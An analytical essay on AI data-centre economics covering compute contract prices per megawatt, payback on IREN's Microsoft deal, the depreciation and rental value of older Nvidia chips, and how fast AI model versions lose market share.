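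Advance sales are better evidence, because they concern capacity that hasn't opened yet. Jassy says AWS, excluding its EC2 virtual-machine service, has largely sold out its capacity for 2027 and sold a good part of 2028, according to DCD's *AWS capacity "largely" sold out in 2027, Amazon CEO claims*. How much those sales protect a new cluster depends on the agreed price and how easily customers can leave.

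## What signed contracts pay for computing power

In disclosed contracts, customers pay about $40m per megawatt-year if they commit for a few months and $10–19m if they commit for five years. Huang's $40bn figure is based on the short-term price.

### Prices by length of commitment

The $40m price comes from CoreWeave. On 17 September 2026 the company said that its third-quarter contracts ran for three to six months at about $40m of annualised revenue per megawatt of power, according to Insider Monkey's *CoreWeave (CRWV) Is Charging More for AI Compute, and Customers Keep Paying*. An annualised figure scales a few months' revenue up to a full year, so at that rate a six-month contract brings in $20m per megawatt and a three-month contract brings in $10m.

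SpaceX's contract with Anthropic looks much longer, but either company can leave on 90 days' notice. Anthropic agrees to pay $1.25bn a month through May 2029, according to a clause of SpaceX's stock-market prospectus quoted in Willison (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) takes its headline figure from the total. Musk later described the deal as a 180-day lease, after which either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. At the full fee, 180 days of rent come to about $7.5bn, a sixth of that total. If the 180 days began in May, they ended in November, and Anthropic is now committed to only three months' rent at a time, or $3.75bn.

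The price per megawatt is harder to work out. Anthropic took all of Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 chips, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Dividing $15bn a year by 300 megawatts gives $50m per megawatt-year, but this is too high because the contract also covers part of a second site. Cape Fear Advisors calculates a rent of $5.27 per chip-hour, which implies about 325,000 chips across both sites. If each draws as much power as those at Colossus 1, the contract covers about 440 megawatts and pays $34m per megawatt-year. Google pays SpaceX $11.46 per chip-hour and has the same right to leave. HSBC estimates that the two deals pay between $22m and $50m per megawatt-year.

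IREN told investors that it was getting more than $20m a year per megawatt of IT load on three-year contracts. It was negotiating others at about $25m, according to The Energy Mag.

Prices in five-year contracts are lower. In May 2026 IREN (2026) announced a $3.4bn, five-year contract to supply Nvidia with chips housed in 60 megawatts of existing data centres, or about $11m per megawatt-year. Cape Fear Advisors concludes that the 60 megawatts are facility power and puts the price at $18.2–18.7m per IT megawatt-year. Microsoft pays IREN $9.7m per IT megawatt-year, and contracts at Nscale, a British neocloud, average $13.45m.

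The table converts these prices to facility power using IREN's ratio of 1.6 watts at the site for each watt of IT equipment. CoreWeave describes its megawatt only as "power required to service clusters", which could mean facility power or IT power. It is also unclear which of the two Nscale's price and HSBC's estimate are based on, so the table gives a range for all three.

| Contract | Buyer's commitment | Published price per megawatt-year | Price per facility megawatt-year | Revenue guaranteed per published megawatt |
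|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, third quarter of 2026 | 3–6 months | About $40m | $25–40m | $10–20m |
| SpaceX with Anthropic and Google | About 6 months, then 90 days' notice | $22–50m | $14–50m | $11–25m at first, then $5–12m |
| IREN, recent contracts | 3 years | Over $20m (IT) | Over $12.5m | Over $60m |
| IREN with Nvidia | 5 years | $18.2–18.7m (IT) | $11.4–11.7m | $91–94m |
| Nscale, average | 5 years or more | $13.45m | $8.4–13.45m | $67m or more |
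| IREN with Microsoft | 5 years | $9.7m (IT) | $6.1m | $48m |

Per facility megawatt, the five-year contracts pay 15% to 34% of Huang's $40m, and none reaches the $17m a year that the illustrative $50bn cluster needs to break even. But IREN builds for much less than Huang's $50m per facility megawatt, so its contracts have to be compared with its own costs.

The table's figures are based on customers staying for the full term, except in SpaceX's contracts. That is a fair assumption for Microsoft. Its standard purchasing terms let it cancel an order with or without cause, but Cape Fear Advisors found that Microsoft's agreement with IREN excludes that clause.

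Microsoft might be able to leave a contract with SpaceX more easily. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect Microsoft to rent three gigawatts from SpaceX at $50bn per gigawatt-year, and they argue that a 90-day exit would leave Microsoft with "zero balance sheet risk". SpaceX would then have spent about $150bn on clusters but be guaranteed only three months' rent, or $37.5bn.

Payments start some time after a contract is signed. IREN's customers must first accept the finished capacity, according to BTW Media. CoreWeave had more than 4.6 gigawatts of power under contract in the third quarter of 2026 but only about 1.7 gigawatts running (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*).

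### What IREN earns from Microsoft

IREN's contract with Microsoft is unusual because both the price and most of the costs are public. It covers four deployments at Childress, Texas, each with 50 megawatts of IT power. IREN is buying $5.8bn of Dell servers for them, or $29m per megawatt. The data centre costs another $14–16m per megawatt, which brings the total to $43–45m.

Microsoft pays $48.3m per megawatt over five years. That leaves IREN $3–5m per megawatt to cover five years of electricity, staff and interest. Interest alone could use up most or all of it. IREN borrowed $3.6bn for the project at about 7.1%. If it repaid the loan in five equal yearly instalments, interest would total about $770m, or $3.8m per megawatt.

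Excluding running costs, the payback period is about four and a half years. If electricity, staff and maintenance cost $1m per megawatt a year, it rises to just over five years, slightly longer than the contract. Bank of America estimates that construction costs $49m per megawatt for a typical site and about $57m for one built for AI. At either figure, the payments would not cover construction.

The contract can still be worth signing because IREN will own the site when it ends. Microsoft also prepaid an amount equal to about a third of the cost of the chips. Suppose IREN received that money when it paid for the site, and Microsoft pays the rest in equal yearly amounts. Per megawatt, with a total cost of $44m and running costs of $1m a year, the NPV after five years is about −$7m at a 7% discount rate. IREN would break even if the site were then worth about $9.5m. A $15m data centre that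 lasts 20 years and loses value evenly would still be worth about $11m, so IREN would make a small gain even if the chips were worthless.

At a 10% discount rate, the site has to be worth about $14m per megawatt after five years. The chips would then have to fetch about $3m, a tenth of their original price. IREN's return therefore depends on what it can earn from the building and the old chips after Microsoft's contract ends.

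IREN's three-year contracts are much better. The company says they pay more than $20m per megawatt a year, which repays the "compute investment" in around two years. The Energy Mag reported this as a two-year payback on capital, but IREN's wording appears to cover only the computing equipment. Two years at $20m would repay $40m of equipment. Adding about $15m for the data centre raises the cost to $55m, which would take 2.75 years to repay before running costs. That is only three months less than the length of the contract.

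### Why short commitments cost more

Customers who cannot wait for computing power pay the scarcity premium. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said revenue and usage had grown at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter, though the company had planned for tenfold growth. Axios reported that Anthropic had been limiting how much customers could use its models, and that SpaceX could supply all of Colossus 1 within the month.

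Building a data centre instead of renting one takes years. *What Is the Point of the Neoclouds?* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon asked the utility Entergy Mississippi for power in April 2023 and wanted it within about 20 months, but the wait for transformers was 48 months. A short rental covers the gap until a company's own buildings are ready. A company that is turning customers away can afford to pay far more than the owner's user cost for those few months.

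Long contracts often start later, when more capacity should be available. IREN signed its contract with Nvidia in May 2026 and plans to start delivering capacity in early 2027. Part of the apparent discount for a five-year commitment may therefore come from the later start.

Customers' credit quality explains less of the price difference than the table might suggest. IREN pays about two percentage points more to borrow for customers with weaker credit than for Microsoft. On a $44m investment, that adds about $0.8m per megawatt in the first year, while the gap between Microsoft's price and IREN's three-year price is more than $10m. IREN may also charge weaker customers for the risk that they stop paying, but these customers reduce that risk by prepaying more than Microsoft did.

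Chips also differ in how much work they do per hour. Colossus 1 contains mostly H100 and H200 chips, which are older than Nvidia's Blackwell generation. This may partly explain why Anthropic pays less than half as much per chip-hour as Google does, even though both can end their contracts with the same notice.

Differences in signing date distort the table the most. IREN said its three-year price had risen by about 125% since November 2025, and its five-year price by about 70%. A three-year price of $20m now would therefore have been about $9m in November 2025, when Microsoft agreed to pay $9.7m for five years. Almost the whole gap between these two rows is due to the later signing date, not the shorter commitment.

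If Microsoft's price is a fair guide to what IREN charged for five-year contracts in November, a 70% rise would bring it to $16.5m per IT megawatt-year. Nvidia's contract is a little higher, at $18.2–18.7m, but IREN also gave Nvidia rights to buy up to 30 million IREN shares. Cape Fear Advisors reports that these rights were valued at $793m. IREN granted them in connection with the supply of chips, but if they were part of the price of the computing contract, Nvidia is paying about $14m per IT megawatt-year.

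### What the prices imply about later years

Sellers in many markets charge more for immediate delivery than for delivery in a year or two, which commodity traders call backwardation. Analysts can use the prices of contracts of different lengths to work out an implied price for each later year, much as bond traders do with interest rates.

If computing costs $20m per IT megawatt-year on a three-year contract and $16.5m on a five-year contract, each megawatt brings in $60m over three years or $82.5m over five. The last two years of the longer contract therefore add $22.5m, or about $11m a year. At Nvidia's five-year price of $18.7m per megawatt-year, they add about $17m a year.

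The same method works for CoreWeave's short contracts, if its $40m a year is also per IT megawatt. Six months at that price bring in $20m, so the other two and a half years of a three-year, $60m contract pay $16m a year. The implied annual price therefore falls mostly early, from $40m to $16m after six months, and is $11–17m in the fourth and fifth years.

This pattern fits a shortage that buyers and sellers expect to ease. Repaying a $55m site over five years at 10% interest takes $14.5m a year before running costs, close to the implied price after six months. An owner earning these prices would recover the $55m in about 2.7 years before running costs, compared with 1.4 years if the price stayed at $40m.

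However, the implied prices are only a rough guide to what anyone expects. They combine contracts from two companies, and the prices for later years are for chips that will be several years old by then. An owner may also accept a lower price in exchange for certainty. CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said in the company's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that a typical five-year contract repays all the debt on its cluster before the contract ends. A company that needs such a contract to get a loan may sign one at $16m even if it expects market prices to average $20m.

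Some sellers prefer a short commitment. Musk said of SpaceX's 180-day lease to Anthropic, "The short term was our request". SpaceX wanted to be able to take the machines back if computing power became very scarce. A 90-day exit clause protects the customer if prices fall and the owner if they rise, so it isn't evidence that either side expected prices to fall.

A company that starts building now can either sign a long contract in advance, at the lower price, or build without a customer and accept whatever the short-term price is when the cluster opens. Today's short-term price, which makes payback look fastest, is therefore available mainly to owners whose clusters are already running.

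### Rising prices and large prepayments

Prices rose quickly in 2026, which is the best evidence against treating long contracts as a forecast that prices will fall. CoreWeave raised prices by about 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter, according to Global Data Center Hub. Together, the increases come to about 37.5%.

Part of this came from CoreWeave passing higher component prices on to its customers. But Agrawal said the value of the company's output had risen faster than the cost of its inputs. The company expected the contracts it signed in the second quarter, before the July increase, to earn margins 5–10 percentage points above those of recent quarters.

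Owners with long contracts missed much of the rise in prices. At a current five-year price of $16.5m per megawatt per year, IREN could charge Microsoft about $1.4bn a year more for the same 200 megawatts. The November contract protects IREN against a fall in prices, but so far prices have risen and Microsoft has benefited.

The shortage that raises the price of new chips also raises the price of older ones. CoreWeave's managers said that two earlier generations of its chips, Ampere and Hopper, rented for 30–50% more in the third quarter than in the second. The company also rented out some of its A100 chips, a model from 2020, on a contract that runs into 2029. It got a three-year commitment on terms typical of a one-year contract, so the customer received no discount for committing longer. This is encouraging for owners, but only a small part of CoreWeave's fleet is due for renewal, and the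 company chose which renewal to describe.

Prepayments are harder to dismiss because the customer has already paid them. IREN's recent customers prepaid 45–55% of the cost of the chips. If the chips cost $40m per megawatt, a 50% prepayment is $20m, or one year's rent on a three-year contract. The prepayment doesn't increase the total the customer owes, but at 9% interest it saves IREN about $1.8m per megawatt in the first year, and it makes the customer less likely to abandon the contract.

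The amount customers have paid CoreWeave for services it has not yet delivered grew by $2.1bn in the third quarter of 2026. The company expects about $9bn more in prepayments and deposits over the following three months, including more than $3bn for machines already running. It pays an average of 7.9% on its debt, so money paid in advance is cheap finance unless it gave customers lower prices in return.

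Lenders have become more willing to make loans that outlast the contracts behind them. In August 2026 CoreWeave closed a $2.6bn loan that runs for about five years, backed by contracts that average about three (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*). If CoreWeave still owes money when those contracts end, it will have to pay from renewals or other income. The loan shows that lenders expect the chips to have customers in years four and five, but it also exposes them to falling rents, a risk that longer contracts protected them from in earlier loans.

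Nvidia partly protects cluster owners against unsold capacity. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) reported that through 2032 Nvidia must buy any capacity CoreWeave cannot sell to others. The contract's value is only about 6% of the $104bn of future revenue that CoreWeave had under contract in June 2026. Nvidia has also made $36bn of commitments to AI cloud companies, which can stop supplying it and sell to other customers whenever those pay more. The owners can therefore benefit from higher prices and still have a buyer if prices fall. But Nvidia would owe the most during a glut, when its chip sales would probably be falling too.

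The largest cloud companies earn more per megawatt than neoclouds do from long contracts. HSBC estimates that they earn $17–18m per megawatt-year, and attributes the difference to shorter contracts, general cloud services and many smaller customers. That revenue would repay a cluster costing $50m per megawatt in a little under three years, before running costs. Selling to a single large lab brings in less. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Microsoft charges OpenAI about $14m per megawatt-year.

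On these figures, Microsoft can rent a megawatt from IREN for $9.7m and earn $17–18m in revenue from it, though the two figures may not be based on the same kind of megawatt. Microsoft would keep close to half of that revenue without buying the chips. A hyperscaler with its own customers therefore has a stronger case for building than a neocloud that has to sell its capacity to a hyperscaler.

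## How fast AI hardware loses value

IREN's return on its Microsoft contract depends partly on what five-year-old chips can still earn. Estimates of how long AI chips last range from two to nine years, largely because people measure different things. A chip's physical life ends when it breaks. Its economic life ends when it no longer earns enough to cover its running costs, or when a newer chip would earn more in its place. Its useful life in a company's accounts is the company's forecast of how long it will use the chip.

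### Chips rarely break

*How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Google Cloud retired its last machines with Nvidia's P100 chip in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch. Microsoft's Azure had dropped the V100 a year earlier, eight years after that chip's launch. Both companies' chips still worked when they were retired.

Staff running the Delta supercomputer in Illinois replaced A100s at a rate of 0.36% a year and H100s at 0.82%. At the H100 rate, a cluster would lose 4% of its chips in five years. The 9% annual failure rate often cited in this debate would destroy 38% over the same period. It comes from Meta's account of training its Llama 3 model, when faulty chips and memory interrupted a job on 16,384 H100s 220 times in 54 days. But Meta was counting interruptions, and as Zeoli points out, most memory errors clear after a restart.

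Delta's H100 rate comes from only two replacements in 146 days, so the true rate could be several times higher. Even then, most chips would outlast the longest useful life companies use in their accounts.

### When to switch off an old chip

Switching off a chip doesn't recover its purchase price, so that price shouldn't affect how long the owner runs it. The owner should keep the chip on as long as it brings in more than switching it off would save.

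SpaceX's Colossus 1, which contains mostly H100s and H200s, draws about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. At the illustrative cluster's running cost of $4m per megawatt a year, each chip costs about $5,500 a year to run. If customers rent it for 60% of the year, the rent must be at least $1.05 an hour to cover that cost. But switching off a single chip may save only its electricity, since the owner still has to pay for the staff and the building. If electricity costs $1–2m per megawatt a year, as Sacks assumed, the chip is worth running at any rent above about 25 to 50 cents an hour.

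A shortage of electricity can end a chip's economic life much sooner. Research Affiliates' *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (2026) gives the example of a 50-megawatt data centre that can't get more electricity from the grid. If new chips do twice as much work per watt, replacing the old ones doubles the site's computing capacity.

Whether this pays depends on what the old chips earn. Suppose new chips cost $33m per megawatt, which comes to $8.7m a year over five years at 10%, and running costs stay the same. If the old chips earn R per megawatt-year and the new ones do k times as much work, replacing them pays when:

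(k − 1)R > $8.7m

If the new chips do twice the work, the owner should replace old chips that earn $12m per megawatt-year. Across the 50 megawatts, revenue would rise from $600m to $1,200m a year, and the new chips would cost $435m a year. The owner should keep old chips that earn $8m per megawatt-year, because replacing them would add only $400m a year in revenue, which is less than the new chips cost. If the new chips do four times the work, replacement is profitable whenever the old chips earn more than $2.9m per megawatt-year. That is below the $4m running cost, so the owner should replace every old chip that still covers its running costs.

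High prices can therefore shorten a chip's life at a site that is short of power, even while the chip is making good money. The rule assumes that the owner can get new chips, that their revenue will hold up for five years, and that they fit the site. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, warns that new chips may need new buildings, power and cooling. The old chips may still have years of work left at a site with spare electricity, and any money from selling them strengthens the case for replacing them.

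### Useful lives in company accounts

In the early 2020s, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft all extended the useful lives of their servers from three or four years to six, according to theCUBE Research. The table shows some of these changes and later ones. The Amazon and Meta figures come from company filings compiled in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* and *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. Alphabet's change is from Elder (2026), *Big tech's $680bn buy-now-book-later problem*, and Microsoft's is from Lair (2026), *Big Tech Spent Over $1 Trillion on AI*.

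| Company | Effective from | Assets | Change in useful life | First-year effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | January 2022 | Servers | 4 to 5 years | Depreciation down $3.6bn, including a change for networking equipment |
| Alphabet | 2023 | Data-centre equipment | One or two years longer | Profit forecast up $3bn |
| Amazon | January 2024 | Servers | 5 to 6 years | Depreciation down $3.2bn |
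| Amazon | January 2025 | Some servers and networking equipment | 6 to 5 years | Depreciation up $1.4bn |
| Meta | January 2025 | Most servers and network equipment | 4–5 to 5.5 years | Depreciation down $2.9bn |
| Microsoft | July 2026 | Data centres and offices | 15 to 25 years | "Minimal benefit" to operating income |

Amazon attributed its 2025 reversal to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. It also took a charge of about $920m for equipment it had decided to retire early, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026). Meta made the opposite change in the same month, which added $2.59bn to its 2025 profit.

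Both companies could be right because, as Cooper points out, useful life depends on how a company plans to use its equipment. Meta ran the chips for its own services and could move old ones to lighter work, while Amazon has to rent its chips to customers who may want the latest model. But pressure from investors can also affect the forecasts. Behind the Balance Sheet argues that even the most conservative finance chiefs felt they had to follow when competitors extended their estimates of how long servers last.

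Microsoft's change in 2026 applied to buildings, so it has little bearing on the dispute about chips.

### What a longer life does to profit

Suppose a company buys $100bn of chips that earn $30bn a year after running costs. The table ignores interest and tax.

| Useful life in the accounts | Yearly depreciation | Reported yearly profit | Value in the accounts after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
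| 3 years | $33.3bn | −$3.3bn | $0 |
| 5 years | $20.0bn | $10.0bn | $40bn |
| 6 years | $16.7bn | $13.3bn | $50bn |

The company pays out $100bn and takes in $30bn a year in every row. At a 10% discount rate, the NPV is about +$14bn if the chips actually run for five years and about −$25bn if they run for three. The useful life the accountants choose doesn't change the NPV. It doesn't change the tax bill either, because American tax law has its own depreciation schedules.

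Depreciation on $100bn of chips adds up to $100bn whatever useful life a company assumes. A longer life moves some of it to later years, and a growing company can benefit from that delay for a long time. If a company starts buying $100bn of chips every year, its depreciation in the third year is $100bn with a three-year life and $50bn with a six-year life. The two figures don't match until the sixth year, and they never match if the company keeps increasing its purchases.

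A company that overestimates how long its chips will last has to record higher depreciation later. Suppose it assumes six years but decides after two that the chips will last only four in total. It spreads the remaining $66.7bn over the next two years, which doubles the yearly charge to $33.3bn, and it doesn't correct the profits it has already reported. Cooper considers this a bigger problem for investors than dishonest estimates. Another problem is that American rules, unlike international ones, don't require companies to depreciate the major parts of an asset separately, so depreciation may be too low in the early years.

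Differences in useful life can also look more important than they are. A company that buys $100bn of chips and expects to sell them for $40bn after three years should depreciate only $60bn, or $20bn a year. A company that keeps the same chips for five years and then gets nothing for them has the same annual charge.

Equal yearly depreciation charges can overstate early profits even when the useful life is right. If the price of computing falls by 40% a year, the illustrative cluster loses about half its value in its first year, but five-year depreciation records only a fifth of its cost as an expense that year. Zeoli similarly argues that six years is not too long a useful life, but that hyperscalers' margins look too good because chips earn most of their money early.

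### Burry's accusation and the replies

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crisis, accused large technology companies of understating depreciation. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". According to *The Useful Life Question*, he named Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle, and estimated that they would understate depreciation by a total of about $176bn from 2026 to 2028. He expected this to inflate Oracle's 2028 earnings by 26.9% and Meta's by 20.8%.

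Burry argued that companies shouldn't spread the cost of Nvidia's chips over as many as six years, because the chips have a product cycle of two to three years. Nvidia replied that its customers spread the cost over four to six years because of how long and how heavily they run the chips, according to the National Law Review. Bloomberg's *Burry Defends His Nvidia Criticism as Company Pushes Back* (2025) reported that Burry stood by his analysis.

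Cluster owners have sided with Nvidia. In his annual letter to shareholders, Amazon's Jassy put the useful life of AWS's chips, servers and networking equipment at five to six years (Fortune, 2026). CoreWeave cited its five-year contracts and a 95% figure for older chips such as the A100 and H100. *Was Michael Burry Right About AI Stocks for the Wrong Reason?* (Duprey, 2026) calls the 95% a resale value, but CoreWeave rents chips out, so it may refer to the rent on renewed contracts. All of these companies would suffer if investors decided that chips lasted three years.

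A new model every two years doesn't make the old one worthless, so the product cycle is weak evidence for Burry's view. The charge of fraud is weaker still, because Amazon and Meta disclosed their changes and the effect on profit. But if he is right about how long chips last, his $176bn estimate is probably too low. Research Affiliates cites a forecast that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would spend $650bn in 2026. If two-thirds of that goes on computing equipment and spending stays level through 2028, writing off that equipment over three years instead of six would add about $430bn of depreciation by the end of 2028.

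Rental prices are better evidence of how fast AI chips lose value than the fact that old chips still work, because rents show what customers will pay for an old chip when they have other choices. As Rajgopal argues, an old chip can still work even if the accounts are wrong or the investment earned too little.

### What older chips rent for

H100 rental prices at first supported Burry's argument. They fell from a peak near $8 an hour in 2024 to below $3 by late 2025, and Research Affiliates reports that spot prices dropped below $1 in early 2026.

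Then, in the spring of 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% increase in H100 rents and launched an index of one-year contracts. According to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, renting an H100 on the trading platform Ornn cost $3.28 an hour by 7 September, up 22% in a month and about half the price of renting a B200.

Measures of H100 rental prices differ. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Even the lower figure is 2.6 times the $1.05 an hour that an H100 needs to cover its running costs. If rents fell by 40% a year from $2.74, they would reach $1.05 when the oldest H100s, which date from 2022, were about six years old.

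The older A100 has also held its value. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that between 1 March and 1 September 2026, the share of listed A100s that were rented rose from 74% to 90%, and the spot price rose by 20%. The number of listed chips grew by 13%, so these increases weren't caused by shrinking supply.

The A100 remains competitive partly because some models suit it. On gpt-oss-120b, an open model that uses only a small part of its network for each token, Ornn calculates that a fully used A100 produces a million output tokens for $0.12, compared with $0.27 on an H100. On a model that uses its whole network for every token, the H100 is slightly cheaper. The gpt-oss-120b tests used different software setups, and the A100's cost per token is low partly because its rent has already fallen, so the result doesn't show the chip has kept its value.

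The oldest chips have lost value even during the shortage. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı) tracks posted rental prices from 75 providers. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median hourly price for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06, while the median for chips released from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60. The providers in the sample change from month to month, which may account for some of the movement.

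Ornn also publishes prices for rentals of different lengths. These imply a price for the fourth and fifth years, which can be calculated with the method used earlier to compare IREN's contracts.

| Chip | Five-year price, as share of one-month price | Implied price in years 4–5, as share of one-month price | Implied yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 80% | 74% | 7% |
| H100 | 60% | 47% | 17% |
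| H200 | 44% | 33% | 24% |
| B200 | 54% | 31% | 25% |
| B300 | 54% | 43% | 19% |

These declines are all much slower than 40% a year, though Ornn's analysts produce the prices and nobody has to trade at them. Newer chips tend to lose more value, which makes sense if shortages are raising their current rental prices more than those of older chips.

Resale prices would be a more direct test, but Rajgopal notes that few used AI chips change hands and that shortages and gluts distort their prices. Another way is to estimate what a buyer should pay from a chip's future earnings. Suppose an H100 cost $40,000 four years ago and now rents for $2.74 an hour, 60% of the time. If rents fall by 17% a year and running costs stay at $5,500 a year, its future earnings are worth about $19,500 at a 10% discount rate. Its book value would be $13,300 if depreciated over six years, $8,000 over five and zero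 over three.

So the evidence to date on the A100 and H100 is against Burry. Research Affiliates estimates an economic life of about three years, but uses a stricter test, which requires a chip to cover its running costs, five-year depreciation and an 8% charge on its remaining book value. To pass in its fourth year, the $40,000 H100 would need to earn about $14,800. At $1 an hour it would earn $5,300, but at $2.74 it earns $14,400, just short of the threshold. A chip that fails this test is still worth running if it covers its running costs, and those later earnings count towards NPV.

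### Why a shortage hides depreciation

An old chip's rent depends on how much work it does compared with a new one and on the general price of computing. Better chips reduce its relative value every year, but during a shortage the general price can rise fast enough to make up for it. That happened to the H100 in 2026, when customers who couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newer chips rented older ones instead, according to 정. The H100's rent rose between August and September, so a depreciation estimate based on those months would show a four-year-old chip gaining value.

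A glut would reduce the chip's value much more than its rent, because the owner would earn less each year and for fewer years. If the rent on the same H100 fell by half, to $1.37 an hour, its future earnings would be worth about $1,900 instead of $19,500, and the rent would cover its running costs for two more years instead of six. Running costs would not fall with the rent, so the owner's margin would almost disappear. The drop in value would be less severe if running costs were lower.

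The accounts would then show the lost value all at once. Rajgopal explains that American rules require a company to write down equipment when its expected undiscounted cash flows fall below its book value. At a rent of $2.74, the H100 would bring in about $24,000 over its remaining life, well above its book value of $13,300. At $1.37, it would bring in only $2,200, and the company would have to record a loss of about $11,400. In practice, companies apply the test to groups of assets, so equipment that earns more can delay a write-down of equipment that earns less.

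Price and lifespan are therefore linked risks. A cluster that opens during a glut would have lower revenue in its first year and fewer years of revenue after that, so changing only one of the two in the NPV formula would miss part of the loss. The lifespans of the A100 and H100 reflect a shortage that arrived during their working lives, and the owner of a cluster that opens in 2028 can't count on another shortage.

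### How much of the spending adds to capital

If chips lose value quickly, much of each year's investment only replaces the value older equipment has lost. Research Affiliates estimates that if chips earn most of their return in three years, only about $215bn of the four companies' projected $650bn of spending in 2026 is a net addition to their capital. With a two-year life, the net addition is $125bn, and even with a seven-year life it is less than 60% of the spending.

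The $215bn figure appears to come from writing off a third of everything the companies spent from 2024 to 2026, including buildings. If a third of the spending went on buildings and power equipment that last 20 years, depreciation would be about $320bn instead of $435bn, and the net addition would be about $330bn, or half the total. The estimate also measures the value of the companies' equipment, not its computing capacity, which is growing much faster because most chips from 2024 are still running.

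An AI cluster can pay back quickly and still require heavy replacement spending. Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) estimate in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that AI data centres have short payback periods, but warn that short reinvestment cycles could create medium-term risks for the economy. A cluster that pays back in two years but needs new chips after three gives its owner one year of surplus before another bill of about $33bn.

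The owner doesn't have to pay that bill, because each new set of chips is a separate investment. A neocloud that expects new chips to have a negative NPV can keep running its old ones until they no longer cover the cost of running them. A hyperscaler that invests partly to defend its cloud business may have less choice. Research Affiliates argues that much of such a company's spending is closer to maintenance than to expansion.

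## What customers pay for AI models, and for how long

The people and companies that buy the output of AI models ultimately pay a cluster's rent. If they stop paying, the chips lose their value, no matter how long they could keep running. Some of the best data on these sales come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from nearly every AI company through one connection. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) used OpenRouter's records in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* to measure how long a model keeps its customers, and found that most leading models lose them within months.

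### How quickly a model loses its customers

Zhang and colleagues reconstructed weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026, mostly from archived copies of OpenRouter's public rankings. Their data cover 358 versions of models from 41 developers. A version is one fixed set of trained weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. They calculated each version's revenue by multiplying its tokens by its list price.

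Of the versions studied, 62 were among the most capable tenth of those on sale when they came out. Losses are counted from four weeks after a version first appears, because developers need time to adopt it. The median leading version had lost half of its share of the marketplace's revenue after 12 weeks, three-quarters after 20 weeks, and 96% after a year.

A model doesn't wear out, and developers rarely change its list price after launch. But during the life of each flagship version from four large developers, rivals released between 48 and 74 comparable models, more than one every two weeks.

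Newer versions from rivals took about four-fifths of the share that leading versions lost in their first year. The developer's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on how closely its versions substitute for one another. This split is less certain than the decline itself. To calculate it, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the appeal of versions at least 26 weeks old stays constant, and measured other versions against them. When they used a 52-week cutoff instead, the rivals' portion fell to 53%.

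Earlier evidence suggests a larger role for a developer's own releases. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while other labs' models lost little. The two findings are compatible if a new version first replaces its predecessor and then loses customers to rivals over the following months. A lab keeps the revenue that moves to its own new version, so its market position can last much longer than that of any of its models. In the archived data, which run to May 2026, Anthropic had the highest revenue of any developer in 106 of 116 weeks.

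How quickly a leading version's share of tokens falls also depends on what customers use the model for. In programming, which makes up half of the traffic that OpenRouter classifies, the share halves in nine weeks. In role-play it halves in about seven months, and in translation it doesn't fall.

### Why the share falls

Zhang and colleagues explain the decline with a logit model, a standard description of how customers choose between competing products. Each customer picks the version with the best combination of capability and price, plus a random element for the customer's particular needs. If sᵢ is a version's share of tokens and s₀ is the combined share of free, small and unranked models, then:

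ln(sᵢ / s₀) = θkᵢ − λ ln pᵢ + other features

Here kᵢ is the version's capability, measured in standard deviations across models, and pᵢ is its price. The estimates are 2.74 for θ and 0.69 for λ. A version that is one standard deviation more capable than another at the same price therefore sells about 15 times as many tokens. A version that costs twice as much as an equally capable one sells 38% fewer tokens.

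A version's capability stays the same after release while its rivals improve. If their capability rises by g a year, the version's share shrinks at this rate:

Yearly fall in ln sᵢ = θ(1 − sᵢ)g

The best models improved by 1.03 standard deviations a year, and a leading version averaged a share of about 1.6% in its first year. The formula gives 2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03 = 2.78, which leaves the version with 6% of its original share after a year. The measured loss to competing products was 2.56, which leaves 8%.

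The estimate of θ comes from which versions customers chose at a given time, not from how fast any version declined, so the close match supports the formula. Zhang and colleagues also compared predicted and measured declines in 12 kinds of use. The predictions were right on average, but the formula predicted a substantial decline in translation that didn't happen.

### A small share of a much larger market

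A version of an AI model can lose almost all of its market share without losing revenue if the market grows enough. Suppose it has 6% of a market worth $100m a month, and a year later it has 0.5% of a market worth $1.2bn a month. It earns $6m a month both times, although its share has fallen by 92%. If the market had only doubled, the version would earn $1m a month.

Something close to the first case happened on OpenRouter. The marketplace's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical leading version's first year. Among the 28 leading versions that developers had not withdrawn by the end of that year, the median version earned only 8% less than after its launch. With a slightly different definition of a leading version, the fall is 39%.

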